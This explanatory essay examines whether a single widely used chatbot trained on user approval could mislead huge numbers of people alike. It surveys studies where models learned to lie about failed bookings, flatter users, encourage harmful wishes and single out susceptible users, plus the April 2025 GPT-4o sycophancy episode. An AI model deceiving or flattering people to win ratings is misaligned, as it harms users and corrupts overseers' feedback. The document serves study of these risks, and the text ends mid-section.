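# Correlated manipulation of users by one widely deployed AI model

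## What is evaluator manipulation, and why might its harm stay local?

Evaluator manipulation occurs when an AI model gains a person's approval by distorting that person's judgment instead of by producing a better output. The possibility arises because developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT partly on human approval, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. When a model misleads one person, the damage usually stays small, because somebody else notices. But a single model may talk to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. If it misleads them all in the same direction, the people who would ordinarily have noticed may share the mistake. The open question is whether deployment on that scale turns a contained fault into a systemic risk, meaning a risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that the system's own means of correction fail. (EU law defines the term more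 narrowly.)

### Training on approval

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. In a second stage, called approval-based training, the model writes answers, and an evaluator rates them or picks the better of two. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more likely, and the developer repeats the cycle with the adjusted model. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer also trains a second program to predict human ratings and uses its predictions to train the chatbot.

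An evaluator is anyone whose judgment decides whether an output counts as good, such as a paid rater, an expert tester or an ordinary user. Developers have mostly relied on paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in using ordinary users, whose ratings cost nothing and reflect what a company wants to sell. Its experiments use a training method that needs only a good or bad label on each answer, because a user typically clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, with no other to compare it to. A user feedback signal is a reward that a developer derives from the ratings or behaviour of ordinary users.

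The cycle measures how good an evaluator thought an answer was, which is usually close to how good it actually was. Williams and colleagues list reasons why the two can differ. People like answers that confirm their views. They rate answers immediately, while bad consequences may take months to appear. They can't see everything the system did, and a few reward bad behaviour on purpose. A model trained to get high ratings can benefit from any of these.

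### A booking that failed

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool and gets an error, but the traveller sees neither the call nor the error. If the assistant reports the failure, the traveller gets annoyed and clicks thumbs down, but if it reports a confirmed seat, the traveller clicks thumbs up and finds out at the airport that the flight was never booked.

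Williams and colleagues trained a model on this situation with simulated users and saw several evasions emerge. Sometimes the model claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether a trip to New York was wise in such weather. In other conversations it asked for more details, as if the tool had never run. Each of these is evaluator manipulation, because it raises the rating only by distorting the traveller's picture of what happened, without improving the service.

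If the tool instead returned a garbled message and the model misread it as a success, the traveller would receive the same false sentence, but it would be a simple error rather than manipulation. Such errors also occasionally lead the assistant to report a failure that never happened and lose a good rating as a result.

In honest persuasion, the assistant would report the failure and argue for the train, with times and prices that the traveller can check. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully accepts it and as coercion if not. Manipulation therefore seems to need some covertness, though how much a person must fail to know is unsettled, since most users understand little about how any AI system works.

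Manipulation does not require falsehood. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and their example of the wider category is someone who keeps a friend from flying by mentioning real recent plane crashes. The remark about the weather in New York could also be true.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It overlaps with manipulation, but the two are not the same. Suppose the traveller thinks twenty minutes is enough for a connection, and the assistant praises the plan. If the praise makes the traveller more confident in a bad plan, and they rate the reply highly because of that, the reply is both sycophantic and manipulative. A traveller who sees through the flattery and enjoys it anyway has kept their judgment, so in that case the reply is sycophantic but not manipulative.

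World tampering means gaining a good score by altering the measured facts, the sensors or the surroundings instead of the evaluator's mind. Here the assistant would forge an entry in the reservation system or overwrite the stored rating. Researchers do not all draw this line in the same place. Carroll and colleagues cite Everitt and colleagues, who use "feedback tampering" for manipulating a user into giving feedback that raises the system's reward without helping the user. Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering with the reward process, so under their usage evaluator manipulation is one kind of tampering. Keeping the terms separate lets us ask whether misleading people is as dangerous as altering what they look at.

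### Whether manipulation needs intent

The word "manipulation" suggests intent, and some definitions require it. Carroll and colleagues sort the literature by four criteria: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. Among the authors they review, Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is both intentional and covert. Baron requires a human manipulator to intend some aim and be reckless about the means, but not to have manipulation in mind. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language agents, do not require intent in their definition.

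Applying the stricter view to a program requires deciding what it would mean for a program to have intent. Carroll and colleagues use the word when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about minds or moral status by using it. They also describe a more exact proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and chose an action at least as good as any other option according to its own model of the world and measure of value. The false booking confirmation easily meets the first two conditions. Testing the third would require extracting a world model and a measure of value from a language model, and there was no reliable way to do that when Carroll and colleagues wrote.

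Leaving intent out of the definition also creates a problem. A model in training produces varied replies, and one of them might be a covert, harmful and well-rated falsehood that never recurs. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts such an accident as manipulation is too lax. They use intent to tell a fluke from a reliable pattern, but a behavioural test could do this too. Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects on the world. In the booking example, a developer could show travellers the tool's error message, train the model again and see whether the false confirmations disappear. If they did, they had persisted because travellers didn't know about the error.

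Financial regulators also differ on intent, which US law requires for market manipulation and UK law does not. For a question about scale, a reliable pattern is enough, because a traveller without a seat is equally stranded whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan. The incentive does matter, and Carroll and colleagues define it with a causal diagram. A model has an incentive to influence people when a path leads from its output to its reward through somebody's state of mind. It may have such an incentive and never act on it because it lacks data or capability. The incentive also depends on the system's power, since there is little reward to gain from changing people when it can hardly do so, and often a lot when it can do so easily.

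### The argument that the harm is bounded

Grant that a model does mislead an evaluator. The case for expecting limited damage rests on four premises:

- Small reach: one evaluator's verdict settles few decisions.
- Sound colleagues: the model has not misled the other evaluators.
- Scattered errors: where other evaluators are wrong, they are wrong in different directions, so their mistakes largely cancel.
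- Contact with the facts: someone eventually compares the claim with the facts, early enough for the comparison to matter.

The booking example fits this picture well, since one traveller loses one trip. Other travellers got truthful replies and rated them roughly fairly, some a little too kindly and some too harshly, and the booking can be checked against the airline's passenger list. The same reasoning applies to a pool of paid raters, where one bad label has little effect among thousands of good ones.

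Even when one model serves most of the evaluators, misleading any one of them usually affects few others, since most people decide only their own affairs. This limit weakens once the developer trains on user ratings, because a misled user's thumbs up then helps shape the replies that strangers receive.

The premise that other evaluators have sound judgment is the most directly undermined. The friend whom the traveller consults, the journalist who reviews assistants and the engineer who samples conversations may all have learned what a good reply looks like from the same model. Even when the premise is true, it can fail to give any protection. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to reserve harmful replies for a vulnerable 2 percent of simulated users. The other 98 percent could not detect the harm, however sound their judgment, because nothing went wrong in the conversations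 they judged.

If the colleagues are unsound for a common reason, they will tend to make mistakes together, which are called correlated errors. If the cause pushes everyone exposed to it in the same direction, the group has a shared bias, which averaging their judgments does not remove. A large group may then be only as informative as a few fully independent judges, and that smaller number is called the group's effective number of judges.

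Whether users discover that a reply is false depends more on the subject than on the number of users. A traveller can discover a false flight confirmation at the check-in desk, but career advice, reassurance about a relationship or a verdict on a political argument may never face a comparable test. Even the traveller's discovery may come long after the model has been rewarded for the false confirmation, because the traveller rates the reply today and flies in three weeks. Discovery also requires an independent check, which is a person or procedure that can notice an error because the source of the error did not shape its judgment. The passenger list meets this requirement, but a second opinion from the same model does not. Where such checks exist, scale may even help, since a million stranded travellers are harder to overlook than one.

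### How many people share a model

In OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users. It gave journalists a figure of more than 1.2 billion on December 2, along with more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. That is about one in seven people alive. The company's earlier disclosures, collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), show how recent this is:

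| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Nearly all of these people use one model. In October 2026 OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Luna to its Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol to the more expensive ones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) notes that one optional reasoning mode stayed on a third model, GPT-6 Astra. If that arrangement still held in December, more than a billion people a week would be using Luna, since only about 100 million customers pay. OpenAI began the rollout to the higher plans on October 7 and scheduled the free plan for the next day, so a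 new habit in a model, good or bad, can reach most users at almost the same time.

ChatGPT has large competitors, so the market may not fully fit the description of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed over a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which gives both figures, cautions against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly ones. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80 percent of the total. It gave the same multiple for ChatGPT over the next largest app alone. Both figures can be right only if that app accounts for nearly all the time spent outside ChatGPT, so the claim deserves some caution.

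A weekly user may also be someone who asked once for a soup recipe. The user counts give an upper limit on exposure but are poor evidence of reliance, which probably varies enormously. Reliance may be growing, though, for tasks like the booking that went wrong. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, browse websites on a remote computer and act without a prompt, and that with permission they can sign in to a user's accounts and pay for purchases. The user still confirms every payment but sees less of the rest of the work.

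### What the answer depends on

Whether the harm stays local depends on how far the model moves people, how similar those movements are, and how many independent checks still work. How far the model moves people means how much their beliefs and actions differ from what they would have been without it. People change their minds anyway, so measuring this requires a baseline, such as a holdout group of users whom the developer deliberately keeps on an older or different model. Similarity matters because pushing all users the same way would give them a shared bias instead of scattered errors. It might also cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of judgments, ideas or expression across a population. None of the three quantities is decisive alone. A strong push does limited damage while enough people outside the model's reach can notice it, but a slight push could matter a great deal if it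 moved a billion people the same way and left few able to notice.

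## How does training on approval give every copy the same habit?

A provider runs many identical copies of a chatbot model on many machines. Every copy uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model replies. The copies' replies differ because users write different things, the provider may put stored notes about the user before a message, and the software chooses each word partly at random. Conversations don't change the weights, which stay the same until the developer trains the model again and installs the result everywhere.

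If a developer trains a model on customer satisfaction scores, a lie that earned high scores in a few conversations becomes more likely in all of them. A customer who doubts an answer and asks again in a new window is asking the same model, with the same tendency to lie. If a travel agency instead paid a thousand human clerks according to the same scores, some would learn to lie about failed bookings and others would not, so a customer who doubted one clerk could ask another.

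### Why ratings reward influence

A training algorithm receives a reply and a score, but not the rater's reason for the score. It therefore reinforces a reply that earned its score by misleading the rater just as strongly as one that deserved the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes the score as a lossy compression of what people want. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training then shifts the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

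Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far a tilt in the reward moves a model. Let x be a user's message, y a possible reply, and r(x, y) the reward that a program trained on human ratings assigns to that reply. If training maximises this reward while penalising distance from the original model, the ideal result is:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β·r(x, y)) ÷ Z

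Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If a user states a false belief, and every reply agreeing with it scores d points higher than every reply correcting it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β·d).

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to score how much replies validated the user in three sets of human preference data. For one of these, HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two replies. The preferred reply was more validating in 35.5 percent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 percent, with ties in the rest. As a rough example, suppose a reward captured only that tilt toward validation. At β = 1, it would multiply the odds of agreement by about 1.43, so a model that had agreed with a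 false belief 30 percent of the time would now do so 38 percent of the time. At β = 5, it would do so 72 percent of the time. The tilt on false beliefs alone may be smaller or larger, since many claims in the data deserved agreement.

A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong habit. But optimisation amplifies only what the reward already favours, and it has little effect where the original model rarely agrees. In the same example, a model that agreed 0.1 percent of the time would agree only 0.6 percent of the time at β = 5. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement, and that this bias predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted.

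Whether raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what the developer asks of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, on invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users choose between two answers, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points. The margin was only 3.4 points in the HH-RLHF dataset. In Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less validating reply. The datasets contain different conversations, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Even so, people's liking for flattery doesn't fully explain why models flatter.

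### Raters who approved wrong answers

An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model on approval makes real people worse at judging its output. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

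After training, the judges' approval rate rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more correct. Where both versions of the model were wrong, the share of errors the judges accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent in programming. In the reading task, it rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that the judges tended to write.

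The share of judges affected matters more here than the average effect. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of the judges, depending on the condition, so one change to a model worsened the judgment of most people who read its output.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to bugs. In the reading task, the program that assigned the reward was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The model was given a passage cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. Training could therefore make the model more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three conditions and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the model no longer exploited the reward. The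 original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

The challenge has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. When they reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, the exploitation did not return, so the cuts cannot be the whole explanation. The fault was also milder in programming, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. The people in the original study did misjudge the outputs they saw, but the experiment is now weak evidence about how often ordinary training on paid raters' verdicts has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training creates an incentive to mislead, and add that production systems have already acted on that incentive, though the developers had trained those systems on feedback from users.

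### What models learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied the case in which the users themselves do the rating. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. After training on these, the team collected fresh conversations from the updated model and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

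| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To lie about the result or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |
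| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her workplace. The trained model compared this to a temporary loan and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

Harmful replies appeared within a few training rounds, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original. No opening situation recurred, so the model had to learn general strategies instead of memorising replies. Some of these strategies carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to advise on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. Ratings from one kind of conversation can therefore change how a widely shared model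 treats people in another.

Wang and colleagues predict that exploiting a flawed reward will grow from a minor local error into a systemic vulnerability as models become more capable and more widely deployed. Their main reason is that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can fail badly on complex real tasks. Another reason is that all copies of a model share the same weights, so the shortcut is present in every conversation.

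The experiments show what a model learns if users reward such replies, but they don't measure how many real users would. The researchers instructed the simulated users what to prefer and made the booking tool fail every time. They call the risky-action setting unrealistic. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was a copy of the original model, which may have made it unusually easy to please.

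Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible and rewarded harmful replies, the model in the therapy setting still learned to reserve such replies for them. Giving everyone the same kind of advice, whether harmful or sound, could not win high ratings from both groups. The model told the groups apart using notes on each user's character, which described some users as far too trusting of the chatbot.

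The model could learn to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention trust. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target susceptible users even faster, perhaps because a description such as "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, so the model had to rely on how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with everyone else.

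The team tried two remedies, and both worked only partly. The first was to mix in standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The second was to have an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about confirmed seats, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead. The judge often missed this new behaviour, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors.

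AI judges can also add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from judges whose instructions either stressed or played down qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions stressed these qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

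### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

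OpenAI's standard pre-release tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which overlap heavily with what the new signal rewarded. A model trained to collect thumbs up would probably do well in that trial whether or not it served people better.

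OpenAI began releasing the new model on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, on a service with a reported 400 million weekly users in February. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including feedback from users, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The user feedback that helped reveal the problem had probably also helped to cause it. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

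In this episode, one update gave the same habit to a very large number of conversations almost at once. The thumbs signal can't be isolated as the cause because OpenAI changed several things together. OpenAI said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift, and it called this assessment early. It had also seen stored memories of users worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they do so broadly.

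This is also not evidence of a plan to deceive. Some people who approved may have enjoyed the flattery without believing it, which would be sycophancy without manipulation. Intent was hard to establish even in the simulated therapy setting. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but that reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

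Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

Other developers have faced the same pressure. In 2025, Han and colleagues trained a model to win positive reactions, which a second program predicted from live traffic. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), they reported a gain with real users but also pressure to exploit the reward.

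*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in production, is more pessimistic about training directly on such signals. In a small study, predicted thumbs up agreed well with the developers' existing measure of quality, but the signal had flaws as a training target. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and pleasantries are common, so the signal favoured flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions. After an experiment with one version failed, the developers kept the signal only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several replies can also amplify such a bias, so this precaution probably reduces the pressure towards flattery without removing it.

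### Treating everyone alike, or only some people badly

Copies of a model that share the same weights can all have a habit that shows up with every user, as the flattery of the GPT-4o update broadly did. They can also all follow the same rule for treating users differently. In the therapy experiment, every copy of the model would encourage a susceptible user and give sound advice to one who wasn't.

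Whether a model learns tricks that work on raters in general or only on certain people depends partly on what it can learn about its raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters on average. When users rate replies, the model has their earlier messages and may have notes the provider stored about them, so training can reinforce tricks that work only on certain people.

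Existing models respond to such notes, though more mildly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality belonged to a different user, so tailoring cannot explain the whole effect. The profiles were synthetic, and the result does not show that these models single out people who are easy to mislead.

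A habit that appears with every user is easier to find, because any tester who samples enough conversations will see it, but it also reaches the people who might have warned others. A targeted habit can still affect many people, even if most users never see it. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were susceptible to the same trick, that would be 24 million people. The 2 percent figure comes from a simulation, and the true share could be far lower or higher.

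A model can have the same habit with all its users without giving them the same false belief. A model that agrees with everyone will tell a socialist and a conservative opposite things, as happened in the political setting. This probably pushes their views further apart, if it changes them at all, though both may come away with the same unearned confidence. By contrast, a model that habitually reports failed bookings as confirmed pushes every affected traveller towards the same false belief, that their booking went through.

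## How far can one model move the people who use it?

A habit that every copy of a model shares does harm only to the extent that it changes what people believe or do. Researchers have measured such changes using models told to persuade people, models told to manipulate them, and models given neither instruction. Experiments with instructed models show what a model can do when somebody wants it to, but only ordinary use shows how often a model does anything similar without being told to.

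Evaluator manipulation requires a model that is trying to win approval, and none of the instructed models was doing that. The experiments therefore measure how easily a conversation moves people, whatever the model's reason. They also use different comparison groups, so their effect sizes shouldn't be compared directly.

### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

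The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.76 points compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.51 points, Grok-3 by 9.05, and an older GPT-4o from August 2024 by 8.62. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the later stage of training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. A developer can therefore change how persuasive a model is with an ordinary update.

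Tailoring the argument to the person helped little. Giving the model details such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons increased the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. A model can apparently change the opinions of people it knows nothing about, using much the same arguments for each. This is consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to single out susceptible users, because those simulated users differed in what they would reward.

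Models moved opinions most when they used facts and evidence. Models told to supply information moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, models also persuaded voters with facts and evidence (Lin and colleagues, 2025, summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

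Part of the effect lasted. One month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

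| Persuader | Shift in opinion against the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. Of these debaters, 43 returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gain from coaching was too small to rule out chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI average.

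The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. Across the persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they suspected a partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If people usually missed a model's errors in this way, somebody outside the conversation would have to catch them.

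In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The team registered its plans for the main experiments in advance but not its plan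 for this follow-up, so the small remaining effect deserves some caution.

### Models told to manipulate

Persuasion with facts, even doubtful ones, engages a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens that reasoning. They distinguish a model's propensity (how often it tries manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards).

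Nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy task, participants discussed a national policy and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

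Roughly a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, to pursue a hidden goal. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest turned over cards with written arguments. These arguments were also one-sided, so the comparison shows only what a conversation adds to one-sided text, which is less than the conversation's full effect.

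The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, among those who initially opposed the position that the model or the cards favoured. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of changing sides were twice as high as with the cards.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal, no deception | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards |
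|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

The model told to manipulate clearly moved people, but in finance and policy it had most of its advantage even without the manipulative instructions. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one manipulative technique, against 8.8 percent for the model told only not to deceive, but this difference had no detectable effect on any policy outcome. In health, however, only the model told to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the cards did.

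The individual techniques also had mixed results. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs if the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it cast doubt on their sources of information or attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, a developer who counts manipulative phrases before a release could badly misjudge how far the model will move people. Such phrases are also hard to count accurately. The AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent on harder ones.

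People's actions changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62 percent of those who had used the manipulative model staked their bonus, against 52 percent of those who had read the cards. Donations in the policy task rose only from 12 to 15 percent, and payments for supplements from 10 to 11 percent. Both of these last two differences could be due to chance.

The result in health may have been weak because participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable there, perhaps because its safety training made it stiff on medical subjects. Another possible reason is that the health cards, which imitated reviews from other users, were unusually convincing.

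Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every outcome. For example, they were more willing to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health tasks, even though their beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pool the conditions, so they can't show whether the model itself had a stronger effect in one country than in another. But the differences make it risky to assume that a result from American users holds for users worldwide. Akbulut and colleagues measured all outcomes immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

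### Models in ordinary use

A model can push people in one direction even without instructions to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own thoughts instead. The researchers told the model to hold one view, told it to hold the opposite view, or gave it no view, and they never told it to persuade.

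The model moved people towards whichever view it was assigned, and more strongly when that view was favourable to feminism. With no assigned view, it still moved people towards a favourable view of feminism. This suggests a built-in bias, though the evidence covers only one topic and one model. Such a bias matters in a widely deployed model because it can influence users even when nobody intends to persuade them.

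Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and changes of opinion, though sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation. It may be that people were persuaded by arguments and that flattery only won their approval. But nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, so there was little variation from which to judge its effects.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations people chose to have with a chatbot, rather than conversations on a topic assigned in an experiment. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. About 60 percent involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

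A small model first removed conversations that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated three kinds of risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues call each kind of risk a "potential" because a transcript can show that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, but rarely shows that it did.

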